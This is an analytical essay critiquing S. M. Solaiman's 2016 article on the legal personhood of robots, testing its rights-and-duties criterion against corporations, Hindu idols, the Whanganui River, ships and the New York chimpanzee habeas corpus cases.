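# Solaiman on the legal personhood of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees

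## The article's question and its test for legal personhood

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a holder of rights, duties or both. Human beings and companies are legal persons, and so are some Hindu idols in India. In *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees* (2016), S. M. Solaiman asks whether robots can also be legal persons. Solaiman derives a test from jurists' writings and court decisions, applies it to corporations, idols, chimpanzees and then robots, and concludes that robots fail it.

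Solaiman, a legal academic at the University of Wollongong in Australia who is also affiliated with a law firm in Dhaka, published the article online in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* on 14 November 2016. Three months later, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic personality" for advanced robots. The print version followed in June 2017 (volume 25, pages 155–179).

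The article's question arises from the problem of who is responsible when a robot causes harm. Solaiman cites 26 deaths from robot malfunctions in the United States over thirty years, and a 2015 study that linked surgical robots to at least 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries there between 2000 and 2013. In June 2015 a robot killed a 22-year-old worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany, and prosecutors had still not decided whom to charge when Solaiman wrote. Robots were also becoming more common, with sales of industrial robots rising 29% in 2014 to 229,261. Liability law treated robots as products, but some commentators, including the criminal-law scholar Gabriel Hallevy, wanted to hold the robots themselves responsible. Solaiman suspects these commentators of wanting to relieve makers and users of liability, and much of the article's hostility to robot personhood comes from that suspicion.

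Personhood would affect liability because others can sue a legal person when it breaches a duty. A legal person can also own and dispose of property, make contracts, and sue in its own name when somebody violates its rights. If a factory robot had this status, someone whose hand it crushed could in principle sue it, although the claim would be worth little unless the robot owned something. Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar whom Solaiman follows on this point, observed that the people or companies behind such a robot would still have to pay unless it earned revenue.

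Solaiman leaves moral personhood out of the article, so he takes no direct stand on whether a robot could ever deserve moral concern. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki explains in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that a moral person is usually a being that can act on moral reasons, though some scholars extend the term to beings that matter morally in their own right. A company can be a legal person without being either. Solaiman does not keep legal and moral personhood entirely separate, however. Near the end he ties rights to moral agency, following a New York court that refused to order a chimpanzee's release, and he quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's denial that a robot is a moral agent.

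### How Solaiman builds the test

Solaiman starts from legal dictionaries. *Black's Law Dictionary* defines a person as a human being or an entity, such as a corporation, to which the law gives the rights and duties of a human being. An Australian dictionary adds that the only criterion is the capability to enjoy rights and perform duties, whether or not the being is human. Solaiman then tries to establish what that capability involves.

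The article's test builds on the idea of a legal relation, which the American jurist Arthur Corbin defined in 1920. If the state compels P, under threat of sanctions, to do something for Q or to refrain from something, then Q has a right, P has the corresponding duty, and the two stand in a legal relation. For Corbin, asserting such a relation means predicting what society will do for one party and against the other through its courts and officials. A car's owner has legal relations with other people about the car, but only a physical relation with the car itself. Corbin held that animals, like cars, cannot have legal relations, even though he accepted that animals can act and refrain from acting.

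According to Corbin, the holder of a right can ask "What must another do for me?" and the bearer of the corresponding duty can ask "What must I do for another?" Solaiman writes that a person who knows she has a right should be able to answer the first question, so the holder of a right needs to be aware of her entitlements and of what others owe her. He similarly concludes from the second question that the bearer of a duty needs to be aware of her duties.

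This inference is invalid as it stands, because its premise covers only people who already know they have a right, while its conclusion covers everyone who has one. An heir who has never heard of a legacy still has a right to it. Corbin's definition also counts against Solaiman's conclusion, since one can predict that a court will act in Q's favour without assuming that Q knows about it. Awareness does matter for *using* a right unaided, but that is a narrower claim.

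Solaiman draws on another American jurist, John Chipman Gray, to explain the role of the will. In *Legal Persons*, a chapter of his 1909 treatise on the sources of law, Gray defined a person in the technical sense as a subject of legal rights and duties. According to Solaiman, Gray held that a right is useless without a will to exercise it, so a holder of rights must have willpower, but a person can have duties without it.

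Arthur Machen, in a 1911 article on corporations, approached personhood through duties. He argued that courts and legislators consider above all whether the law can address its commands to the candidate, and that only a rational being capable of feeling and volition can understand a command and act on it. This conflicts with Gray's view. If a duty can bind a being that has no will, as Gray thought, then the ability to understand commands cannot be a condition of bearing duties. Solaiman cites both without reconciling them. His final list follows Gray in linking awareness and choice only to rights, but in his discussion of duties he requires awareness for those too.

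The last part of Solaiman's derivation concerns the purpose of personhood. Bryant Smith argued in 1928 that personhood exists chiefly to help an organised society regulate human conduct. Solaiman adds the main legal duties from Henry Terry's 1916 analysis of rights and duties. These are not to injure or kill, not to take property in violation of others' rights, and, for those who possess dangerous things, to keep those things from doing harm. His examples of dangerous things are ferocious animals and, in brackets, industrial or social robots. He therefore treats robots as objects that somebody has a duty to control well before he applies the test to them.

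From these materials Solaiman draws three attributes of legal personhood:

1. A person must be capable of being a subject of law.
2. A subject of law must be able to exercise rights and to perform duties.
3. The enjoyment of rights requires awareness and choice.

The second attribute is the most important, and it requires both rights and duties. Many legal theorists require less. Kurki distinguishes several versions of what he calls the Orthodox View of legal personhood, and under one of the most important versions, having any right or any duty is enough. Solaiman's test follows the stricter view that requires both, and adds a mental requirement.

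### What becomes of awareness and choice

In his conclusion, Solaiman calls the capability of rights and duties the "sole attribute" that courts consider when no statute defines a person. He no longer lists awareness and choice. He may mean that capability already includes them, because nobody can exercise a right without choosing to. This would fit his view of corporations, which he says have awareness and willpower, as well as rights and duties, through the people who run them. But he also accepts from the New York chimpanzee cases that autonomy and self-determination do not justify granting rights.

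The two positions are compatible if personhood requires awareness and choice as well as the ability to perform duties. That is probably the best version of the test, but it makes the word "sole" misleading, and the mental requirement still depends on the weak inference from Corbin's questions.

### Capable in fact or capable in law

A second difficulty is that the word "capable" has two meanings. It can mean that an entity has the understanding and self-control needed to exercise a right or perform a duty. It can also mean that courts and legislators treat the entity as a possible holder of rights and duties, whatever its mental powers. Kurki warns that the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers may take "capacity for rights" in the first, factual sense, while in discussions of legal personhood the phrase typically refers to the second, a legal status.

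Solaiman's materials support reading personhood either as a legal status or as a matter of facts about minds. The formula he takes from the New York court describes a person as any being "whom the law regards as capable of rights and duties", and the word "regards" suggests a status. His own additions about conscious choice and understanding commands concern facts about minds.

The readings differ sharply in the case of a newborn child. She cannot answer either of Corbin's questions. She does not know that she has entitlements, makes no choice about them, and cannot understand or obey a command. If "capable" means able in fact, she lacks the second and third attributes and is not a legal person. Kurki calls this consequence of the rights-and-duties view unpalatable. It also contradicts current law, under which human beings are legal persons from birth. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights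 gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law.

If "capable" means treated as able, a baby passes the test. In a typical Western legal system, she can own property, and a representative can make contracts and bring lawsuits in her name and ensure that her contractual duties are performed. Kurki calls the baby a *passive* legal person and an adult of sound mind an *active* one, because the adult runs her own affairs and answers for her own conduct.

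The test's first difficulty is with rights, because legal theorists disagree about what it means to hold one. According to the will theory, a right is a power to control other people's duties, for example by enforcing a debt or waiving it. According to the interest theory, a being has a right when somebody else's duty serves its interests. As Kurki points out in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, infants hold no rights under the will theory, so they are not persons if personhood depends on holding rights. Solaiman's account of a right as an option, exercised by conscious choice, is close to the will theory. But he also cites the jurist John Salmond for the idea that a holder of rights must be capable of having interests that others can affect, and a newborn clearly has such interests.

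Solaiman does not discuss the problem that some human beings, such as infants, fail the test. He adopts Gray's classification of the persons that legal systems may recognise, which gives infants as an example of "abnormal" human beings, and then confines his analysis to animals, inanimate objects and incorporated entities. One could defend this by applying the test only to nonhuman candidates. That defence would need a separate argument for holding a robot to a standard that many human beings do not meet, and it would be hard to reconcile with the dictionary rule that the criterion is the same whether the being is human or not. A defender might reply that newborns will grow into the required abilities, but Solaiman does not argue this, and it would not help adults who have permanently lost them.

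How much the test can prove about robots depends on how we read it. If we read it as factual, it excludes the robots of 2015, but it also excludes newborns. If we read it as a test of legal status, newborns pass, and a robot fails only because no legislature or court has yet given it rights and duties. This accurately describes the law in 2016 but is no argument against changing it, because a legislature could appoint a representative for a robot much as the law provides one for a baby. To exclude robots but not newborns, Solaiman needs a further premise about why some entities may rely on human representatives and others may not.

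### Which robots, and who pays instead

Solaiman limits his conclusion to the machines of his day, mainly industrial robots that "exercise some degree of self-control as programmed" and service robots such as those that clean houses, cook in restaurants or look after children and the elderly. He considers fully autonomous robots a long way off, so he concludes that robots are "yet to be competent" to have a personality of their own and that attempts to obtain it will probably fail "at this stage".

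These qualifications make sense only on the factual reading of "capable", because better engineering can bring a machine closer to understanding commands but cannot by itself give it a legal status. If the obstacle to personhood is a lack of ability, the conclusion has to be checked again as abilities change. By 2023 Kurki thought the startling development of AI might quickly turn the legal personhood of AI systems from a theoretical idea into a reality.

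For now, Solaiman wants liability to stay with existing legal persons. When a robot causes harm, the people or companies on the supply side, the user side or both should be liable, depending on what caused the malfunction and on their involvement or fault. He notes that others would place liability mainly on one party, either owners, by analogy with pets, or manufacturers, under product liability law. He proposes a mandatory insurance system for harm where nobody can find a fault or a scientific explanation. He does not specify who would pay the premiums or who would have to prove that no fault could be found.

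David Vladeck, an American law professor, suggested in 2014 that fully autonomous machines might one day become persons under civil law and carry insurance themselves, with owners and others contributing to the cost. Solaiman finds this self-contradictory because other persons should not have to pay for the insurance of a machine that is a separate person. Still, an injured worker might notice little difference between the two schemes, since an insurer, not the robot, pays in both.

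Solaiman's main reason for preferring his own scheme is deterrence. He argues that fear of liability makes people comply with the law, and that if robots became persons, their makers and users would escape liability and take less care. But Solaiman himself stresses that managers can be liable for wrongs committed through a company, even though the company is a separate person. A statute that made robots persons could keep their makers and owners liable in the same way.

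## Corporations and idols: personhood through the people behind them

Corporations and Hindu idols are difficult cases for Solaiman's test, because neither has a mind and yet he accepts both as legal persons. He explains this by pointing to the people who act for them. Supporters of robot personhood usually compare robots with corporations, so he needs an explanation that admits corporations and excludes robots. He does not number the steps of his argument, but there are four:

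1. A corporation or an idol cannot know, choose or do anything by itself.
2. Human beings know, choose and act for it, so its rights and duties are in effect theirs.
3. A robot has no human beings within or behind it in this way.
4. The personhood of corporations and idols is therefore no reason to make robots persons.

### Three theories of the corporation

The leading case on corporate personhood is *Salomon v Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in November 1896. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and five children held one each. The company also owed him £10,000, secured on its assets. When it failed, the liquidator argued that the company was Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts. The Lords held that the company was a separate person responsible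 for its own debts, and that Salomon's secured loan ranked ahead of the claims of ordinary suppliers. Lord Cooke, in *Turning Points of the Common Law*, treats the decision as one of four great cases that changed the common law's direction.

Because a company is a separate legal person, it can make contracts and sue in its own name, so nobody has to list every shareholder in a claim. Its creditors are paid from its assets before the shareholders' personal creditors, and shareholders cannot withdraw their investment when the company gets into trouble. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust its promises.

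Legal theorists still disagree about what this separate person is, and Solaiman describes three theories. According to the artificial person theory, a corporation is a legal fiction that the state creates to make trade easier. The English legal historian F. W. Maitland thought the only thing such an entity could do itself was appoint an agent. Solaiman illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar P. W. Duff, in which shareholders pass three resolutions: to appoint an employee, to accept an offer and so make a contract, and to incite somebody to commit a crime. Only the appointment is the corporation's own act. The others are acts of its agents or, under some laws, not acts at all.

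According to the aggregate theory, a corporation is a group of people. Victor Morawetz, who wrote a treatise on corporations in 1886, held that its rights and duties are those of the people who form it. Supporters of the real entity theory, such as the German jurist Otto von Gierke, reply that a new body forms when people organise themselves, and that the state only recognises it. Machen also supported the real entity theory, and argued that a thing the state has created cannot also be fictitious.

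Solaiman calls the aggregate theory "largely redundant", because the shareholders of large corporations became too numerous and scattered to control them. He says that most people now regard corporations as real. But he explains why corporations deserve personhood by saying that their rights and duties in effect refer to those of the individuals behind them, which is very close to Morawetz's view.

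This tension matters for robots. If corporations are legal fictions, a legislature could create another fiction for robots. If corporations are real entities, people must still form them, but the rights belong to the corporations themselves. Solaiman's second step requires a corporation's rights and duties to be those of its members, which is true only under the aggregate theory.

The aggregate theory also fits the cases badly. If Salomon's company had been only its members, Salomon would have lost. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance Co* (1925), a man sold his timber to a company he owned and then insured it in his own name. When a fire destroyed it, the insurers owed him nothing because the company owned the timber.

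Solaiman may be making the weaker claim that a corporation's gains and losses eventually fall to human beings. Fines reduce the value of the shares, and profits reach shareholders as dividends. That is true, but a robot's gains and losses also fall to its owner.

### Whose mind counts as the company's

Solaiman's test requires awareness and choice. A corporation meets this requirement through imputation, meaning the law treats the acts, knowledge or will of certain people as the corporation's own. His main example is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, a House of Lords case reported in 1972. A Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and put full-price ones on the shelf. The store manager had failed to check. Tesco argued in its defence that it had taken proper precautions and that someone else was at fault. The Lords accepted this because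 only senior executives were the company's "directing mind and will", and a store manager was not one of them.

So the law did not treat the fault of a person within the company as the company's own. The example shows that a legal rule has to select whose knowledge and actions count as an organisation's, because having people inside it does not settle this. Legal systems choose differently, and Germany, for example, fines corporations for regulatory offences but does not hold them criminally liable. If imputation depends on legal rules, a legislature could also decide whose knowledge and choices count as a robot's.

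### The Mullick family's idol

The main case on idols arose from a family quarrel in Calcutta. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu, installed an idol in his house and provided for its worship in his will before he died in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son Jadulal dedicated a building to the idol. The deed barred anyone from removing the idol unless the family provided another building of equal or greater value. Jadulal's three sons later took yearly turns conducting the worship. One of them, Pramatha, moved the idol to his own house during his turns. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna, by then an adult, objected on the basis of the deed. The case reached the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for British India.

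Lord Shaw (1925), in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, held that a Hindu idol is a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. Its custodian, the *shebait*, looks after its interests with powers like those of the manager of an infant heir's estate. In the lower court, a lawyer had argued that the idol was family property and that Jadulal could have thrown it into the river. Shaw rejected this and said that a custodian has no power to destroy or degrade an idol. The idol's own will counted in deciding where it should be, and its guardian was to express that will in a way consistent with proper worship.

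Solaiman concludes from this case that an idol's rights and duties are "those of the individuals having managerial powers". But the comparison with an infant heir suggests otherwise, because the heir's property does not belong to the manager. The end of the judgment is even harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Shaw noticed that the brothers were arguing about their own rights and that nobody represented the idol, although the result could vitally affect its interests. He sent the case back so that the High Court could appoint a "disinterested next friend" to speak for the idol, which would have been unnecessary if the idol's rights were simply its managers' rights. He also wanted the women of the family to take part, because they were entitled to worship the idol but not to manage it.

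The case drew some notice in England, where *The Times* discussed it in a leading article and Duff's *The Personality of an Idol* (1927) recommended it to students of jurisprudence with no particular interest in Hindu law.

Solaiman cites a 1991 case, *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, to show that idols are legal persons in India but not in the United Kingdom. The case concerned a figure of the god Shiva that a labourer had found in Pathur, in southern India, in 1976. Bumper bought it in London from a dealer who gave a false account of its history, and the police seized it. The temple at Pathur joined the case to claim it.

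The Court of Appeal let the temple sue, so the case is only partly about non-recognition. An equivalent temple in England would not have been a legal person, but the court respected the status that Indian law had given this one. Lord Justice Purchas explained that this was awkward because English law reserved legal personality for corporations and similar groups of people, and the temple was on one view "little more than a pile of stones". His description of English law supports Solaiman's idea that a juristic person must consist of human beings, but the court still accepted a claimant that did not fit that description.

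### Where an idol's personality lies

India's Supreme Court examined the doctrine at length in a dispute over a site in Ayodhya, where a mosque had stood and where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born. An earlier judgment had divided the site. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Ayodhya Title Dispute*, the court overturned that judgment and awarded ownership of the site to the deity, Shri Ram Virajman.

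The Supreme Court of India (2019) held that an idol's legal personality lies in the pious purpose of the person who endowed its worship. The image is only the physical form of that purpose, so the legal person survives if the image is lost. The court relied on an older case in which a flood had washed away an idol. The idol's managers refused to conduct worship at a replacement and argued that the endowment had ended. The judges in Calcutta disagreed because the managers still had the land they had been given to support the worship.

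The court also explained why judges had adopted the doctrine in the nineteenth century. People had given large areas of land to temples without creating trusts, and it was unclear who owned the land. Managers could neglect or sell it and keep worshippers out. Treating the idol as the owner gave courts a way to stop them, so legal personality served partly to protect the endowment from its managers.

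Part of the judgment supports Solaiman's argument. The Supreme Court of India accepted that an object cannot express a will and that human beings ultimately benefit from its personhood. But those human beings are the worshippers, who may have no part in managing the idol. A judge in Madras had suggested in 1904 that the law could have made the community of worshippers the legal person instead. He preferred the idol because people already spoke of it as a person.

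The court saw no theoretical limit on what can be a legal person, and said that even an abstract idea could be one if this served a suitable purpose. But it refused to treat the land at Ayodhya as a person. The Hindu reported that the judges feared people outside the faith would lose their property rights if faith alone could turn land into a person. On this approach, whether something should be made a legal person depends on what that would achieve and whom it would harm.

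### What Solaiman says about robots

Hallevy, a criminal-law scholar who wants to hold robots responsible, asks, "Why should AI entities be different from corporations?" He argues that the law punishes corporations even though they have no souls either, and that AI systems are taking a growing part in human activities. Solaiman replies that punishing a corporation punishes the people who own or manage it. A fine costs the shareholders money and gives managers a reason to prevent the next offence. If a court fined a robot that had no money and no shareholders, nobody would lose anything.

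This is a good reply about punishment but a weaker one about compensation, which is the purpose of Vladeck's self-insured machine. For compensation, it matters that the injured person receives the money, whoever provides it.

Having objected that other people would pay for a robot's insurance, Solaiman anticipates the question of who pays for a corporation's. He answers that the corporation does, and that it is made up of human beings, whereas a robot is only made *by* them. He regards this difference as decisive. But a company pays its premiums from its own funds, which come from investors, lenders and customers. A robot with money from similar sources could do the same.

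Bertolini points out that the people behind the robot would still pay. If a manufacturer has to fund the robot's liability, the victim might as well sue the manufacturer. This may show that robot personhood is pointless, but not that it is impossible. Bertolini also makes an exception for robots that earn revenue, which some robots could do.

### Are idols and rivers composed of people?

Solaiman sometimes says that corporations and idols are both "composed of" human beings. This reasonably describes a corporation with shareholders and directors, but an idol is made of stone, metal or wood, and its managers and worshippers are not parts of it. He admits that idols and robots are both artefacts that somebody could destroy, but says the idol differs because it is a juristic person. That is circular, because the question is why an idol can have this status when a robot cannot. Kurki avoids the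 problem by denying that idols are legal persons, but Solaiman accepts that they are.

The Whanganui River in New Zealand is a useful second test. In March 2017, a few months after Solaiman's article appeared online, Parliament passed an Act that made the river and its surroundings a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. The Crown nominates one of its two guardians, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. Together they exercise its rights and perform its duties, and their legal appointment is enough for them to do so. A defender of Solaiman could say that the river does have people within it, because the Whanganui tribes regard themselves and the river as inseparable, but the Crown's nominee need not share that relationship.

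Ships are a closer parallel to robots, because they are machines that move and cause accidents. Under maritime law, a claimant can have a ship arrested and sue the ship itself, even if its owner is abroad and never appears in court. The Supreme Court of India used this example to explain why courts create legal persons. It quoted Bryant Smith, from whom Solaiman also takes his account of the purpose of personhood. Smith argued that treating a ship as a person is an effective way to control the conduct of its owner and others.

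Solaiman's third step would be stronger if it were about who acts. An idol moves only when somebody carries it, so any act attributed to it is the act of a person who can answer for it. A robot may turn a corner without anyone having decided that it should, and if it then hits somebody, there may be no human decision to impute to it. This distinguishes robots from corporations and idols, but it has the odd result that a robot fails to qualify for personhood because it can do more by itself than an idol can.

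A robot could still have a guardian despite this difference. A river's guardians do not choose when it floods, but they can still look after its interests and answer claims. A robot's guardian could not control it from moment to moment but could maintain it, withdraw it from use and pay for the damage it caused.

### A delivery robot with a guardian

Suppose a legislature makes a delivery robot a legal person and appoints a licensed guardian to manage its affairs. The robot makes 9,000 deliveries a year at £3 each, so it earns £27,000. The guardian spends £18,000 on electricity, repairs and their own fee, spends £4,000 on insurance, and puts the remaining £5,000 into a reserve. The insurance covers up to £1 million per accident after the first £2,000.

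The robot can now have rights and duties as an idol does. If a restaurant fails to pay £900 for deliveries, the guardian sues in the robot's name. If the brakes become unreliable, the guardian must take the robot off the road. If the robot breaks a cyclist's leg and a court awards £40,000, the reserve pays £2,000 and the insurer pays £38,000. If the guardian knew about the brakes and did nothing, the cyclist can sue the guardian too, just as managers can be liable for wrongs they commit through a company. The law would attribute the guardian's knowledge and choices to the robot. Solaiman says that corporations and idols meet his test in this way.

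The money comes mainly from customers, which puts this robot within Bertolini's exception and answers Solaiman's question about who pays for the insurance. His third step fails as a general claim because the law can appoint a person to stand behind a robot.

Solaiman's worry that makers and users would escape liability is harder to answer. If the robot injured someone who then needed £1.5 million for lifelong care, the insurance and the first year's reserve would fall £495,000 short. The victim would bear this loss unless the statute required more insurance or kept the manufacturer and operator liable as well. A manufacturer would also have less reason to make its robots safe if it could leave them with small reserves and face no further claims itself.

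Much of this is already possible without a new kind of legal person. One human being can form a company, transfer a single robot to it and buy the same insurance. The company could be just as unable to pay for a serious accident, but courts already have rules for holding the people behind it liable in some cases. A legislature that gave robots their own legal status would have to write such rules for them and would need a reason why having a company own the robot was not enough.

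## Chimpanzees: why autonomy and self-awareness were not enough

Some supporters of robot personhood base their case on AI systems' own abilities. They say these systems communicate, know about themselves and the outside world, act with some degree of intention, and are somewhat creative. In a second argument, Solaiman responds by comparing robots with chimpanzees, which are autonomous and self-aware and can communicate. New York courts heard evidence of this and still refused to treat chimpanzees as persons, because they cannot bear legal duties. Solaiman concludes that the same abilities cannot make robots persons.

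Even if this is right, it shows only that the abilities are not enough by themselves. It does not rule out personhood for a robot that had them and could also bear duties, so Solaiman also needs to show that robots cannot bear duties. He argues that they cannot because they are manufactured products with limited, programmed self-control.

### Tommy, Hercules and Leo

In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, petitioned three New York courts for habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. One petition concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him on a trailer sales lot in Gloversville. The group argued that nobody could lawfully confine Tommy, and it wanted him moved to a sanctuary. It did not allege cruelty or ask for better conditions. The trial judge heard only the group's side and denied the petition.

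Peters (2014), writing for five judges of an intermediate court, rejected the group's appeal in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. She accepted that the lack of precedent did not settle the matter, because courts had extended habeas corpus over time, but she gave two reasons for not extending it to chimpanzees. The first was that, under social contract theory, society grants rights to its members in exchange for their express or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. The second was that legal definitions of a person mention duties as well as rights. Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for what they do, so she thought it inappropriate to give them a legal right to liberty. She added that the legislature already protected animals from cruelty and could protect chimpanzees further.

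Solaiman presents a passage as the court's holding, but it does not appear in the opinion and reads like an editor's summary. This matters little, because the opinion makes the same main point. His claim that the New York courts require a person to understand and follow the law's commands matters more. Peters wrote about bearing duties, submitting to responsibilities and being accountable, and one can understand a command without being accountable for disobeying it.

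The other case concerned Hercules and Leo, two young male chimpanzees that Stony Brook University had used since 2010 for research on how primates move. Jaffe (2015), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, ordered the university to justify holding them, so that a judge would hear both sides. According to Davis (2025), a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, no American judge had held a habeas corpus hearing for an animal before.

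The group submitted affidavits from nine experts, mostly psychologists and primatologists, who described chimpanzees that use sign language, recognise themselves in mirrors and reflect on their own behaviour. Chimpanzees also play imaginary games, have a sense of humour and become depressed when a member of their group dies. The group argued that courts could use a legal fiction to treat chimpanzees as persons, as they do with corporations, but only to give them the right to habeas corpus. It pointed out that other common law countries had recognised a river, a mosque and an idol as persons. It also argued that freedom from detention is an *immunity*, a right that limits others' legal power over its holder, and that the holder of an immunity need not be able to bear duties.

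Jaffe dismissed the petition on 29 July 2015. Solaiman calls this a landmark judgment of the New York Supreme Court, but that court is a trial court, and the state's highest court is the Court of Appeals. An intermediate court above Jaffe's had decided *Lavery*. Neither the Court of Appeals nor the intermediate court for her own district had ruled on the question, so she had to follow *Lavery*. She said that arguments about its errors were "immaterial" to that obligation, and that efforts to extend rights to chimpanzees might some day succeed.

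Solaiman writes that both courts "categorically rejected" personhood for chimpanzees, and he cites *Stanley* for the principle that autonomy and self-determination are no basis for rights. But Jaffe dismissed the petition in *Stanley* because *Lavery* was binding precedent in New York, and her decision adds very little to the reasoning in *Lavery*.

### Jaffe's "all-or-nothing" remark and Solum's argument

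Jaffe also said that, when establishing rights, the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" way, in which persons have rights and duties and things do not. Solaiman uses this against intermediate proposals, such as Peter Asaro's suggestion that robots could be "quasi-persons" with only some rights and duties. But Jaffe was describing how the law "presently" works, and she went on to give examples that don't fit this description well. New York lets people name a pet as the beneficiary of a trust, and one court considered a cat's interests when deciding who should keep it. She concluded that whether something counts as a legal person depends largely on context.

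The most careful case for AI personhood that Solaiman discusses is by the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim the constitutional rights of a person. He argued that we would have "very good reason" to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind its behaviour were relatively similar to those of the human mind. Solum did not say that any machine met these conditions, and he was hesitant to give AI even a borderline status.

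Solaiman replies that the same point failed in *Stanley*, although the court considered it carefully and had credible evidence about chimpanzees. This does not answer Solum, because Jaffe never decided whether humanlike minds are a good reason for personhood, and a ruling on what New York law requires could not show that they are not. Solum's trustee also differs from a chimpanzee in the ability to perform duties, which *Lavery* made decisive. A trustee manages property for somebody else and owes that person duties of care and loyalty, so an AI that could do this job would have an ability that no chimpanzee has.

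### "Rights and duties" or "rights or duties"

The requirement of duties rests partly on a misquotation. In *Lavery*, Peters quoted John Salmond's textbook *Jurisprudence* from the seventh edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, where a person is any being the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". Lo (2019) reports in *What Is A Legal Person?* that Salmond wrote "rights or duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project noticed the mistake in 2017 and wrote to the dictionary's editor, Bryan Garner, who corrected it in the eleventh edition. Lo was writing for the side that lost *Lavery*, but Garner's correction supports his account.

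A petitioner has to show more if a person must be capable of rights *and* duties than if either will do. Under the first definition, a chimpanzee's inability to bear duties is enough to exclude it, while under the second, a chimpanzee with a single legal right is a person. Salmond's actual wording, "or", would not have won Tommy's case, since the judges would still have had to recognise a right to liberty, but it would have removed one of the reasons for refusing to.

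Solaiman wrote before anyone had noticed the mistake, and he repeats the quotation from *Lavery* as judicial authority. The Australian dictionary he cites also refers to Salmond, so it may not be independent support.

Some of Solaiman's other sources still support his argument. The dictionary's own definition of a person, as an entity with the rights and duties of a human being, does not come from Salmond. But the ninth edition, which Jaffe quoted, says "most of the rights and duties", so a person can apparently lack some of them. Gray's definition of a person as a subject of legal rights and duties also supports Solaiman, although it may describe persons in general without requiring each one to have both.

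*Lavery* also cited cases from three other states. An Arkansas court had repeated the dictionary definition. A Louisiana court had said that the purpose of classifying something as a person is to help determine its rights and duties, and a Pennsylvania judge had written that personhood comes from the ascription of rights and duties, not from being human. None of these statements addresses a being that has rights but no duties. The Pennsylvania statement suggests that a legislature could make anything a legal person by giving it rights and duties.

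The remaining argument, based on the social contract, does not depend on Salmond. The petitioners in *Stanley* objected that courts have granted habeas corpus to people outside any such contract, including slaves and foreign detainees at Guantánamo Bay. In her dissent in a later Michigan case, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Welch (2026) adds a historical objection from a brief by three academics. Locke and Rousseau believed that people have natural rights before they form a society, and that governments exist to protect those rights. On that view, people do not earn their basic rights by accepting duties.

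Solaiman's rule is therefore a fair summary of the decision in *Lavery*, but it has much less support as a general account of legal personhood. His best remaining argument for it relies on a version of social contract theory that two of the theory's main founders did not hold.

### Infants and people in comas

In 2018 New York's Court of Appeals declined to hear another appeal on behalf of Tommy and a second chimpanzee, Kiko. Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with this result on procedural grounds but criticized the lower courts' reasoning. He wrote that human infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's baby or for a parent with dementia. Newborns are already a problem for Solaiman's test, and Fahey's examples show that the problem arises even when the only right at issue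 is habeas corpus, as in the cases Solaiman relies on.

Peters had anticipated the objection in a footnote to the 2014 *Lavery* decision. The footnote conceded that some human beings are less able to bear duties than others, but said that human beings "collectively" have this ability and that nothing in the decision limited any human being's rights. In 2017, a second intermediate court answered similarly in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, describing infants and comatose people as members of the human community. The court also confirmed part of Solaiman's reading by noting that the judges in 2014 had not disputed chimpanzees' cognitive or social abilities. Fahey thought the appeal to the human community amounted to saying that chimpanzees belong to the wrong species.

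The community reply is stronger than Fahey allows. Every adult who bears duties was once an infant and may one day be in a coma, so people who agree to live under common laws have good reason to protect anyone in those conditions. They have no similar reason to protect chimpanzees. But while this explains why they would include infants, it does not explain why they would have to exclude everyone else, and they might choose to protect chimpanzees out of concern for the animals.

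Solaiman would also have to change his test to use this reply. He asks whether the candidate itself, human or not, is capable of rights and duties. If membership of a duty-bearing community is enough, a robot's personhood no longer depends on its own abilities. It depends on whether the robot belongs to the community of the people who build, own and work beside it, or whether robots form a separate group that bears no duties, and the chimpanzee cases do not help to decide this.

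Fahey preferred to ask directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, and he thought the answer depended on what chimpanzees are like. He cited evidence that they remember the past, plan for the future and control themselves. Autonomy matters a great deal on this approach, but Solaiman thinks the New York cases showed that it does not.

### The cases since 2016

American courts have continued to refuse habeas corpus to animals. This supports Solaiman's prediction, but only some of the judges have given his reasons.

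Solaiman's strongest support comes from New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which refused a petition on behalf of an elephant, Happy, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), over two long dissents. The majority said that animals cannot be held legally accountable, "neither individually nor collectively" (quoted by the Michigan Court of Appeals, 2025). It thus adopted both the duty requirement and the reply that human beings bear duties as a group. When Solaiman wrote, the requirement had the authority of only an intermediate New York court.

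The Michigan case concerned seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo. The Michigan Court of Appeals relied mainly on the common law's treatment of animals as property, citing the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone and old cases about hunting and dogs. It added that an exception for intelligent animals would have no natural limit. Duties were secondary in its reasoning. The court turned to the social contract only when explaining why it would not change the law, quoting Hobbes that one cannot make a covenant with beasts because they do not understand our speech.

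On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review that decision, without ruling on its merits. Welch, the only judge to write a dissent, questioned whether the older cases were relevant to habeas corpus. She also argued that the social contract reasoning would exclude humans who cannot make decisions for themselves. In August the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

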